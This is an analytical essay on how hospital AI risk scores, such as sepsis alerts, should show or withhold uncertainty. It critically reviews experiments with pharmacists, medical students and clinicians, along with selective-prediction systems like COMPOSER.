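At the bedside, the percentage and its cause matter more to the clinician than the patient's rank. One physician would use the score to find patients to worry about, but not to judge whether treatment was working. After giving fluid for low blood pressure, this physician would recheck the pressure 15 and 30 minutes later. Those readings are a better guide than a general score, which may not include the treatment or may take an hour to update.

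### Why staff stop responding

Even quick checks take up a lot of clinicians' time when many alarms are false. The original Epic Sepsis Model did poorly in Michigan when researchers counted only the scores from before treatment began. Its successor did much better in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it fell only slightly when the researchers counted only the scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

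With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within 12 hours. At five minutes per check, that is roughly two to three hours of work per case. Many of the alerts would be repeats for the same patients. Of the encounters flagged at least once, 13% to 26% involved sepsis. Muting repeats for eight hours cut the number of alerts substantially but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

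Of the 80 Penn State trainees who knew the sepsis alert, 50 complained of alert fatigue. Among the 67 who found at least one of the two sepsis tools unhelpful, about three-quarters said that the alert appeared for patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and more than two-thirds said the same of patients already under treatment. Only 14% of the hospital's trainees answered the survey, and annoyed users may have been more likely to respond. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a health system where staff acknowledged just 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Staff may have read some of the others, but people who dismiss alerts this often can't be relied on to notice the rare one that matters.

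Alerts from wearable monitors have caused similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that 30 of 48 studies reported mainly negative effects of alerts. It also describes alarms being deliberately disabled or avoided because nursing staff had previously experienced unsustainable fatigue.

Slow responses to alerts may increase deaths, though the evidence is indirect. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a five-hospital study of an alert system called TREWS in 6,877 patients with sepsis. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. But the study did not assign response times at random, so prompt responses may partly reflect better staffing or patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise.

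Having a person relay alerts reduces some of the burden. The Duke physicians said that a nurse's call got their attention in a way that pop-ups did not, but they still found the calls disruptive, particularly when the nurse told them nothing new. Nurses learned to group several patients into one call and to avoid shift changes. After the interviews, the hospital stopped requiring calls about patients for whom the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

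Concern about responsibility is another reason clinicians resist risk scores. Nurses at Duke recalled that some physicians feared a malpractice suit if they declined to treat a flagged patient who then developed sepsis. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of professionals' views, found that nurses and physicians hold the clinician finally responsible for decisions, regardless of the alert. Showing a range might ease the fear of a lawsuit by giving the physician a documented reason not to treat, but it might equally worsen that fear by leaving a record that the patient's risk could have been as high as 24%.

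### Wanting to know the uncertainty

Health professionals say they want to know how uncertain a model is. In the survey described in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, 22 of the 23 participants agreed that this was important, 10 of them strongly. But people tend to agree that more information would be good when asked in a questionnaire. Schwartz and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians about CONCERN, a tool they had on the ward. None asked for a certainty figure or any measure of accuracy until the interviewer raised it, though they then said it would be helpful. They mostly checked the tool against the patient.

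The survey also shows why such requests are a weak guide to what improves decisions. Its participants had wanted explanations almost as much as information about uncertainty. Each participant decided whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19, using a tool that scored the likely severity of the infection. The tool showed only its score and recommendation for the first five patients, then added the factors that had contributed to the score for the other five. Overall, the explanations did not significantly improve satisfaction, trust or understanding.

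The tool wrongly recommended discharge for two of the ten patients, one in each half. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed the wrong advice when they saw the score alone, and 11 did when they also saw an explanation. The explanation may not have caused the difference, since the two conditions involved different patients and everyone saw them in the same order. No one judged the cases without the tool, so some participants might have discharged these patients anyway.

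The tool did not show how uncertain its scores were, so the study could not test the feature participants had most wanted. An uncertainty range might not have helped these two patients anyway. Both needed admission because of their cancer treatment, but the tool predicted only how severe their COVID-19 was likely to be, and that prediction could have been correct and had a narrow range.

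## Experiments that state the AI's uncertainty

Clinicians say they want to know how uncertain a model is. To test whether this information improves their decisions, researchers have to give some clinicians a prediction alone and others the same prediction with its uncertainty stated. They have done this with pharmacists checking pills, medical students choosing drugs and nurses planning shifts, but apparently not with clinicians using a hospital risk score.

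### What a fair test needs

Both groups need to see the same predictions, because a display attached to a better model will look better however it presents uncertainty. The model also has to be wrong in some cases. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment on strep throat in which the AI's recommendations were always correct. Such a test would favor any display that made clinicians follow the AI more often, even if it also made them follow the AI when it was wrong. If all the predictions were wrong, the test would favor a display that made clinicians doubt everything.

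Results are also hard to interpret without a comparison group. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts viewed images of blood cells alongside a model's prediction and its uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. The paper concludes that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent over-reliance. But every expert saw the scores, and without them the number might have been 20. Some of the wrong predictions also had low uncertainty scores, so the scores gave the experts no reason to doubt them. A fair test should report how much the stated uncertainty differed between right and wrong predictions.

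Researchers also need to measure whether clinicians' decisions were correct. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on MRI scans. When they saw the AI's uncertainty, they rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 and took 39 seconds per review, compared with 3.2 and 45 seconds when they did not. This is an improvement if the outlines were accurate, but not if the physicians were approving errors faster. Trust ratings also may not reflect behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, notes that clinicians' reliance on an AI can change while their stated confidence does not. In the strep throat experiment, more agreement with the AI was associated with lower trust in it.

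### Thirty pharmacists checking pills

Three papers from 2025 describe a single experiment, in which 30 American pharmacists checked pills with an AI's help. All three papers list the same registration number. The researchers registered the experiment only after running it, which left them more room to choose which results to emphasise.

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports pharmacists' decisions to accept or reject filled medicine bottles. Each pharmacist compared photographs of the bottles with reference photographs, 100 times with AI help and 100 times without. Fifteen pharmacists, chosen at random, saw only whether the AI classified the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line as matching, with four green ticks meaning "accept".

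The other fifteen also saw a histogram of 50 probabilities. To produce it, the model analysed the same photograph 50 times, each time with a random selection of its network's connections switched off. The histogram had a tall peak when the runs agreed and was flat when they did not.

The model normally identifies over 98% of pills correctly. The researchers included extra errors so that pharmacists would encounter enough of them, and the model's advice was right in 82 of the 100 cases.

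| AI's advice | Cases per pharmacist | Correct decisions, ticks only | Correct decisions, ticks and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a correct bottle | 60 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject a wrong bottle | 22 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reject a correct bottle (AI wrong) | 16 | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Accept a wrong bottle (AI wrong) | 2 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All cases | 100 | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Without AI help, the pharmacists were right 91.3% of the time, but they were looking at different photographs, so the comparison with the AI groups is only approximate.

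Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists against advice to accept the wrong medicine. They base this on two cases, which 15 people in each group saw. The group shown uncertainty as a histogram got 25 of its 30 decisions right and the other group got 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the 82 cases in which the AI was right, pharmacists who saw the histogram rejected more bottles, both correct and wrong, than those without it. Over all 100 cases, they accepted about one fewer wrong bottle and rejected about two more correct ones. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well people tell two things apart, regardless of whether they lean towards one answer. Calculated from the pooled decisions, d′ is about 3.1 with the histogram and 3.0 without it. The histogram therefore seems to have made pharmacists more cautious without making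 them much better at spotting wrong bottles.

The one exception was when the AI told pharmacists to reject a correct bottle. Those with the histogram overruled it more often, perhaps because some of them noticed that the AI was unsure. This result contradicts Lester and colleagues' claim that the histogram made pharmacists more likely to reject bottles whatever the AI advised.

The extra caution looks worthwhile in the experiment, because accepting the wrong medicine is surely more than twice as bad as rechecking a correct bottle. But 24% of the bottles were wrong, compared with the 1.5% of prescriptions that Lester and colleagues cite for real pharmacies. Suppose a pharmacist checks 1,000 bottles, 15 of them wrong, with an AI whose advice is always right. At the rates in the table, a pharmacist shown the histogram would needlessly reject about 50 more bottles and catch 0.6 more wrong ones,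 or nearly 80 needless rejections for each additional error caught. That might still be worthwhile if a second look takes ten seconds. Pharmacists would probably also behave differently if errors were this rare.

### Faster decisions, longer looks and mixed trust

Pharmacists with the histogram also decided faster, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds depending on the type of case. The histogram may not have been the reason. That group was about seven years younger on average, and only one member had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the other group.

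Tsai, Kim and colleagues, in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, used webcams to track the pharmacists' eyes. Those with the histogram looked longer at the photograph of the filled bottle (a median of 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80). This fits the idea that uncertainty prompts people to check the evidence again. But just before deciding, they were looking at the histogram in half of their checks and at the filled bottle in only 24%, compared with 48% for pharmacists who saw just the ticks.

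The researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same experiment. Tsai and colleagues favour the simpler display for this task because the histogram may overload users, while Lester and colleagues prefer the histogram because they think it makes dispensing safer.

Kim, Marshall and colleagues, in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, had pharmacists rate their trust in the AI after each case, once they had learned whether their decision was correct. By the end, trust was higher in the histogram group. The paper gives a p-value of 0.04, which matches a one-sided test. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.07, so the evidence for higher trust is weak.

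With the histogram, trust also rose more when the AI correctly approved a bottle and fell more when it approved a wrong one, as well-informed trust should. But trust also fell when the AI correctly rejected a wrong bottle, whereas it rose in the group without the histogram.

The pharmacists may have misunderstood what the histogram measured. Kim and colleagues describe it as the probability that the AI has identified the pill correctly, but Tsai and colleagues describe it as the probability that the pill matches the prescription. If the bottle holds the wrong pill and the AI identifies that pill with high confidence, the probability would be high under the first description and low under the second. A pharmacist who expected a match probability could have seen a high figure beside advice to reject the bottle and concluded that the two conflicted. Clinicians could misread a hospital display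 in the same way if it shows "90% confidence" without stating what the 90% refers to.

### Definite and probabilistic advice to medical students

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student worked through 15 exam-style cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. In a typical case, students chose which of five drugs a 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack should take for his cholesterol and other blood fats.

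Students first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, and divided the points again. They earned more money when they put more points on the correct drug. GPT-4o was right in 73% of cases, while the students alone had scored 62% on similar questions.

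The researchers randomly assigned students to receive either definite advice ("AI recommends medication B") or probabilistic advice ("70% medication B, 30% medication A"). Half of each group also got a written explanation. The table shows the average number of points, out of 100, that students put on the correct drug after seeing the advice.

| | Definite advice | Probabilistic advice |
|---|---|---|
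| AI right, no explanation | 89.0 | 85.7 |
| AI wrong, no explanation | 10.4 | 18.2 |
| All cases, no explanation | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| AI right, with explanation | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| AI wrong, with explanation | 7.3 | 11.6 |
| All cases, with explanation | 72.1 | 70.4 |

Without explanations, students scored 7.8 points higher with probabilistic advice than with definite advice when the AI was wrong, and 3.3 points lower when it was right. The AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. If students reacted the same way to an AI with a different accuracy, probabilistic advice would do better when the AI was right less than 70% of the time, and definite advice would do better above that.

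This comparison changed more than the statement of uncertainty, because the probabilistic advice also named a second drug. When the AI's first choice was wrong, its second may often have been right, so students could have scored higher just by putting some points on it. Khanna and colleagues treat the two formats as containing the same information, which is true in their mathematical model but not of the advice students saw. To test uncertainty alone, they could have compared "B, or possibly A" with "70% B, 30% A".

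The experiment suggests that probabilities bring people's reliance closer to the AI's real accuracy. Khanna and colleagues used how far each student moved their points to calculate the AI accuracy that the student's behavior implied. Without explanations, students given definite advice acted as if the AI were about 90% accurate in the cases where it was right and 80% accurate where it was wrong. With probabilistic advice, the figures were 78% and 72%, much closer to the true 73%. These figures may need correcting, because one of the paper's tables lists 516 wrong recommendations in the probabilistic format and another lists 649.

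### Explanations and stated uncertainty together

Explanations increased the points students gave the correct drug by 6.3 when the AI was right and reduced them by 4.9 when it was wrong. GPT-4o can justify a wrong answer as easily as a right one, so a convincing explanation is little evidence that the answer is correct. Explanations did the most harm to students who had chosen the correct drug before seeing wrong advice. These students ended with 36 points on that drug if the AI gave no explanation, and 21 if it did.

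Khanna and colleagues expected probabilities to limit the harm explanations do when the AI is wrong, but report that probabilities made it worse. In those cases, adding an explanation lowered students' performance by 6.6 points in the probabilistic format and 3.1 points in the definite format. The researchers suggest that a persuasive explanation makes an uncertain recommendation seem safe.

The evidence for this interaction is weak. The two losses differ by 3.5 points, but their standard errors are 2.4 and 2.1 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. The students who saw probabilities also had more points to lose. Even with an explanation, they put 11.6 points on the correct drug when the AI was wrong, compared with 7.3 for students who got definite advice and an explanation. It would therefore be a mistake to remove probabilities from a display because of this result. The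 case for being careful with explanations is stronger, especially when the model is unsure.

### What physicians were not asked about certainty

*Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the protocol for a study of 420 American family and internal medicine physicians that would vary the certainty of an AI's output. The physicians would read a story about a patient in three parts. A computer would randomly choose one of two versions of each part: a higher-risk or lower-risk decision, more or less information about the AI, and higher or lower certainty. Neither of the protocol's two hypotheses concerned certainty.

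*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, September 2026) describes the third part as a difference in the AI's recommendation. In one version, the AI placed the patient in the 95th percentile for "compatibility" with treatment and recommended treating her. In the other, it placed her in the 52nd percentile and recommended against treatment. The paper reports no effect of this difference on the physicians' ratings or decisions.

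Such a result would have been hard to interpret anyway. A patient in the 52nd percentile has a middling score, but that score could have very little uncertainty. The recommendation also changed with the percentile, so a physician who responded differently might just have been following the recommendation.

Half the physicians in the study read about five extra sentences of general information about the AI, covering where developers had trained it, on what data, and its area under the curve. This had no significant effect on their confidence or on how effective they thought the AI was. We can't infer from this how physicians would respond to learning how reliable the model is for one patient. The outcomes were also ratings and hypothetical choices, with no correct answers to compare them with.

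### Is lower confidence a harm or a correction?

In the rota study by Rollwagen and colleagues, twelve ward managers or their assistants and four nurses rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.0 out of 7 without uncertainty bands around the forecasts and 3.9 with them. They identified the days that needed a staffing change about equally well in both cases. Their average score, which accounted for both missed days and false alarms, was 0.96 without the bands and 0.94 with them, where 1 is perfect.

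A drop in confidence is a correction if people were overconfident and their confidence falls most where predictions are least reliable. Suppose a clinician feels 90% sure of every judgement but is right 75% of the time. A display that makes her 75% sure of every judgement corrects her average confidence but does not show her which patients to reassess. A better display might leave her 90% sure in three-quarters of cases and 30% sure in the rest, which keeps the average at 75% and shows her which patients to reassess.

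Rollwagen and colleagues took one confidence rating for each version of the display, so they could not check whether confidence fell more on uncertain days. They also drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the width of a band did not measure how reliable the forecast was.

Some of the fall in confidence was probably due to confusion about the chart rather than the uncertainty it showed. Participants averaged 0.38 on the same scale when asked to pick the day with the lowest uncertainty about care needs, and 0.31 when asked to pick the day with the highest uncertainty about absences. They often chose the day when the band reached its highest or lowest point instead of the day when it was widest or narrowest. A short note explaining the band did not solve this.

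Confidence partly recovered, to 4.4, when the display also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out, but the improvement was not statistically significant. This addition may be useful, but practice could also explain the improvement, because all participants saw that version last and one said they felt a little more confident "by the third time".

The effect of stating uncertainty also depends on what people do with their doubt. One participant said they would plan spare staff if uncertainty about absences was high, while another asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" On a ward, a nurse who becomes less sure of a 12% score might repeat the vital signs, which takes a few minutes, or wait for the next score before calling the physician, which could delay treatment by an hour.

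### A trial that adds intervals to probabilities

A registered trial at the University of California, San Francisco, comes closer to testing whether a risk score needs a range. According to its registry entry, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* (NCT07457840), about 100 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants will each assess eight invented patients with chest pain or breathlessness. They will estimate the probability of five diagnoses before and after seeing an AI's output. They will also choose tests and treatments.

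The trial tests two changes to the display, separately and together. One adds a 95% confidence interval to the AI's probability. The other combines the AI's output with the clinician's first estimate, so a clinician who starts at 20% would see 43% if the AI's finding tripled the odds.

Half of each clinician's cases will have deliberately misleading predictions. This meets one of the main requirements of a fair test, but the main analysis will average over accurate and misleading cases, which can hide opposing effects. In Khanna and colleagues' study, probabilities helped when the AI was wrong, hurt when it was right, and seemed to do nothing overall. The UCSF researchers plan to examine the two kinds of case separately only in secondary analyses, and the trial may be too small to do that well. It is also unclear from the entry whether the misleading predictions will have wider intervals.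 If they don't, the intervals won't help clinicians detect them.

In May 2026, the entry listed the trial as not yet recruiting, and it contains no results.

### From single cases to hourly scores

Searches of PubMed and a preprint server found no randomised test of an uncertainty display on a continuously updated hospital risk score. The searches were not exhaustive, so such a test may exist. Until one is found, conclusions about wards have to rely on experiments on other tasks, and some of those results apply poorly to wards.

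The biggest difference between these experiments and ward use is what the comparison group sees. The pharmacists without a histogram and the students with definite advice got a plain recommendation with no probability, so stating uncertainty gave the other groups a probability that these groups lacked. A ward nurse who sees a 12% risk already has a probability, and the open question is whether adding "8% to 24%" improves what she does. The students' results are therefore better evidence for replacing a bare "high risk" alert with a percentage than for adding a range to a percentage.

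Judging whether a risk score is wrong is also harder than checking whether a pill matches its prescription, because a patient with a 12% risk may deteriorate even if the score was right. Researchers could avoid this problem by using old hospital records. They could hide a recorded lactate result, show clinicians the score calculated without it, either with or without its range, and see who asks for the test. The hidden result would then show whether the request was useful.

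The experiments mostly leave out the option of asking for more information. The students had to answer with the information they had, and the pharmacists could only look at the same photographs again. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) lists similar simplifications in its experiments on physicians, including very little information about each patient and only two possible actions. Ward staff can usually get more information before deciding, so the experiments may underestimate the benefit of showing uncertainty.

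These experiments may also underestimate the extra work that showing uncertainty creates. The pharmacists finished in about an hour, and the researchers had paid them to look at every case. A ward of 30 patients with hourly scores produces 720 scores a day. When the AI correctly approved a bottle, the histogram increased needless checks by 5 percentage points. If a display had the same effect on the ward and staff looked at every score, they would make about 36 more needless checks a day. At five minutes each, these checks would take three hours and add to alert fatigue.

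Experience could also help clinicians, but they get less feedback on wards than the pharmacists did in the experiment. The pharmacists learned within seconds whether each decision was correct, so they had a chance to work out when to heed the histogram. A nurse may not learn for hours whether a patient deteriorated, and by then her own response may have changed the outcome.

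## Experiments and systems that withhold unreliable predictions

The pharmacists and medical students saw every prediction, however uncertain. A system that uses selective prediction hides any prediction that fails a reliability test and tells the user it has done so. A hidden prediction can't mislead anyone directly, and the clinician has no interval to interpret. But its absence can also affect decisions, as it did in an experiment with 259 clinicians.

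### Fewer errors, fewer patients helped

Selective prediction needs a measure of reliability, a cutoff and a message to the user. The measure might be how closely the models in an ensemble agree, or how much the patient resembles those in the training data. A stricter cutoff usually makes the remaining predictions more accurate but leaves more patients without one. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces the study of this trade-off to work by Chow in 1970.

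In *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor*, Van Opstal, Kia and colleagues (2024) measured it using data from a drug trial in people with a first episode of psychosis. Their neural network predicted whether a patient's symptoms would be in remission after 4 or 10 weeks. To estimate its uncertainty, they ran it with random parts switched off, much as the pill-checking researchers did. They sorted the predictions into seven categories, from "definite no-remission" through "unsure" to "definite remission". The table shows median results across six versions of the task, which differed in how much data the model had and how far ahead it predicted.

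| Predictions used | Patients with a prediction | Predictions that were correct | Wrong predictions per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 61% | 39 |
| All but the middle "unsure" category | 90% | 67% | 30 |
| Only "probable" and "definite" | 48% | 86% | 7 |
| Only "definite" | 16% | 95% | 1 |

The strictest cutoff removes nearly all the errors but leaves 84 in 100 patients without a prediction. The analysis was retrospective, so no psychiatrist used the predictions, and it can't show how doctors would have treated the patients who got none.

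The accuracy figures may also be too favourable. In one version of the task, the model was right for 52% of all patients. Predictions were rated "probable" or "definite" for 57% of patients, and the model was right for 73% of that group. The predictions left out must therefore have been right only about 24% of the time, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss. A good reliability measure should leave out predictions that are close to guesses, so the accuracies at different levels may not be directly comparable.

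A cutoff can also affect some groups of patients more than others. The cancer model that Riley and colleagues cite was less certain about Black patients, so a single cutoff would withhold more of the predictions for those patients. Theoretical results summarised by the Stanford AI Lab suggest that selective prediction is rarely a good way to fix differences in accuracy between groups.

### Hiding wrong predictions from 259 clinicians

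The experiment with clinicians used the records of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Participants were mostly physicians, with some nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In an online survey, they judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct answers.

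Each participant assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI used chest X-rays and other clinical data to score each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Of the participants, 125 were randomly assigned to see all of its scores and 134 to see a display that hid the unreliable ones. Three of the six patients had at least one inaccurate score.

The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. They hid 28 of the 135 predictions. About 10% of the hidden predictions were correct, compared with 91% of the other 107. A system in real use would not have the correct diagnoses, so it would hide some good predictions and show more bad ones. Choosing by hand let the researchers study how clinicians react to a hidden prediction separately from how well software selects which ones to hide.

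Before continuing, participants in the second group had to answer a question about what a hidden prediction meant. The correct answer was that the tool might or might not "believe" the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

The table shows the results for the diagnoses on which the AI was inaccurate.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
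|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment was not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the display hid the wrong predictions, diagnostic accuracy returned almost to its level without AI. Hiding them eliminated nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment seen when they were shown, but none of the extra missed treatment. With this display, clinicians missed 35% more needed treatments than with no AI (42% against 31%, a statistically significant difference) and 18% more diagnoses. If a missed pneumonia is much worse than an unnecessary course of antibiotics, this display could do more harm than no AI on these cases, despite similar accuracy.

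When the AI was accurate, it raised the share of correct diagnoses from 80% to 86% in both groups. Weighted by the 135 predictions, overall diagnostic accuracy was about 77% without AI, 80% with every prediction shown and 81% with the wrong ones hidden. Hiding predictions therefore added only one or two percentage points compared with showing them all, even though the choice of which to hide was nearly perfect.

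These results also suggest roughly where a cutoff might go. Showing predictions that were right 91% of the time raised diagnostic accuracy by 6 points, and showing those that were right 10% of the time lowered it by 10. If the effect changes steadily between these two points, a prediction helps more than it hurts once it is over about 60% likely to be right. A system that showed only predictions with at least a 95% chance of being right would withhold many useful ones.

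Clinicians always assessed the patients without AI first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the change in their later answers. Tiredness alone probably does not explain the missed treatments, because these did not increase for the diagnoses on which the AI was accurate. Comparing the two AI groups avoids this problem, since both saw the AI at the same stage.

### Why a blank may be read as reassurance

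The experiment measured what clinicians decided, not how they interpreted hidden predictions. The researchers suggest that some clinicians took a hidden prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had correctly answered the question about what it meant. People are used to software that notifies them only when something is wrong, and most hospital alerts work that way.

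Alternatively, the visible scores may have drawn attention away from the hidden one. Suppose the display shows a high score for heart failure, a low one for COPD and nothing for pneumonia. A clinician may treat the heart failure and give pneumonia too little thought, without concluding that the blank ruled it out. Participants also rated cases as slightly harder when predictions were hidden (1.27 on average, against 1.17 without AI), which does not suggest that they felt generally reassured.

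Another experiment could distinguish between these explanations by asking clinicians to guess the hidden score, or by hiding all three scores at once. The result would affect the design, because a clearer message might correct a misunderstanding, while a checklist of all three diagnoses might work better against distraction.

Experience with decision support tools may reduce missed treatments when predictions are hidden. Among participants who had never used such a tool in practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with hidden predictions than without AI, compared with only 2 points higher among those who had. But the researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced participants were also older and more often physicians.

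Hiding predictions worked better in Bondi and colleagues' experiment, in which people looked for animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's prediction, a message that the AI had deferred to them, both, or neither. Showing only the message significantly improved their accuracy. Participants may have taken it as a sign that a photograph was difficult and looked more carefully.

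Two features of that task favoured hiding the prediction. Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which made its predictions no better than guesses. Participants also answered only one yes-or-no question about each photograph, so they had no other predictions to distract them. A ward display with one risk score is more like this task than like the display with three diagnoses, but a nurse has many other things to look at besides the score.

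### COMPOSER and the unfamiliar patient

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, withholds its score when a patient's data differ too much from its training data. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues developed and tested it with data from 515,720 patients in emergency departments and intensive care units at two health systems (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021).

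The network first shrinks old measurements towards the average. At the setting from which training starts, a day-old result counts for only 54% of its distance from the average. This makes use of a result's age while limiting what the network can learn from how often staff order tests, a habit that varies between hospitals. The familiarity check, a form of conformal prediction, then works roughly as follows:

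1. Condense the patient's data for that hour into a short list of numbers.
2. Compare the list with those for two reference sets of past hours, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without.
3. For each set, find the share of past hours that are at least as unusual as the new one.
4. If either share is above 5%, calculate a risk score. Otherwise, mark the hour "indeterminate".

For example, if 3% of the hours in the sepsis set and 8% in the other are at least as unusual as the patient's data, the patient gets a score. If the figures are 3% and 2%, the patient doesn't. The check only tests whether the data look familiar, so a patient who passes can still have an uncertain outcome, such as a 50% risk, which the psychosis predictor might have called "unsure".

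COMPOSER withheld between 14% and 25% of hourly scores, depending on the hospital and unit. In intensive care, it withheld 12% to 14% of scores in the period around the onset of sepsis and 25% to 28% of the others. A withheld score is therefore mildly reassuring on average. If 3% of all hours fall in the sepsis period, about 1.5% of the hours with withheld scores do. But some scores are withheld because staff have measured very little, and a withheld score is not reassuring for those patients. About 1% of patients with sepsis had every score in the sepsis period withheld, so the system could not have warned staff about them.

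At the second health system, COMPOSER had 86% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network in intensive care and 78% fewer in the emergency department. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the indeterminate label, but the simpler network also lacked the adjustment for old measurements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding scores. The reported precision in intensive care also rose only from 23% to 24%, when 86% fewer false alarms should have raised it to about 67% if both models caught about the same number of cases.

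### What the hospital evaluation measured

COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. It calculates the risk of sepsis in the next four hours and updates the score every hour. If the score is above the threshold, an alert listing the main reasons for the score appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can reply that they don't suspect infection, that treatment is under way or that they will notify the physician immediately. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month on average, and in more than half of the replies, nurses said they would notify the physician.

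In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch of the model, COMPOSER, with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model that accounted for season, illness and earlier trends predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER, a difference of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths avoided. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis care was also 5 percentage points higher than predicted.

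More than half of the estimated fall in mortality depends on the statistical model's adjustment. Actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The adjustment is reasonable, since the period after the launch was mostly winter, when sepsis tends to be deadlier.

The alert may also have changed which patients counted as having sepsis. The definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, so an alert that prompts both can add milder cases. The number of patients with sepsis rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, though their illness at onset was about as severe as before. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and the study had no other emergency department as a comparison over the same months.

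The evaluation tested the whole programme, including staff training and feedback, and did not measure the effect of withholding scores. The hospital could have measured this by randomly assigning patients to COMPOSER with or without the familiarity check. Boussina and colleagues describe an alert for high scores but no message for indeterminate hours. If nurses saw nothing when a score was low or withheld, they could not tell the two apart, and the system was withholding predictions without the notice that selective prediction calls for.

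Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledged that it was not obvious how users should treat an indeterminate hour differently from a low score. They suggested grouping indeterminate hours by how high the hidden score was and how much data was missing, and recommending an action for each group, such as ordering laboratory tests. They also proposed tracking the share of indeterminate hours, because a rise could mean that the model needs retraining.

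A later system from the same hospitals, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, still withholds scores for unfamiliar data and adds a check for doubtful scores. When COMPOSER's score falls in a range where alerts are seldom correct, the system uses a language model to evaluate 19 possible conditions, including sepsis and illnesses that resemble it, such as influenza and worsening heart failure. For these scores, looking for more evidence seems better than showing no score, provided the language model's answer is reliable.

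### Hide the score or mark it as unreliable?

Whether to hide an unreliable score depends on why it is unreliable. For the man with no lactate result, hiding the 12% would remove a good reason to call the rapid response team, so it would be more useful to show the score with a label naming the missing test. For a pregnant woman scored by a model trained without pregnant patients, there is little evidence that the score is accurate, and staff may rely on it despite a warning. Hiding her score is safer, as long as the display gives the reason.

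Hiding some scores may also change how people treat the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with people making a series of personal finance decisions. The AI either always gave advice or withheld it at random, and its advice was always sound. Withholding some advice made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the rest, apparently because they had less advice to weigh against their own judgement. Other people tended to become less likely to accept the remaining advice. Hospital staff may respond differently, since clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment diagnosed equally well from the accurate predictions whether or not the display hid others.

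None of these experiments involved a score that disappears and comes back. Suppose the 71-year-old woman's score is 9% at 3 p.m., blank at 4 p.m. and 14% at 5 p.m. At 4 p.m., the nurse could assume that the risk is still 9%, that it has fallen or that the software has failed. At 5 p.m., the nurse can't tell whether the risk rose steadily or jumped in the last hour. The score may have returned only because a new blood test made the woman's data similar enough to the model's training data again.

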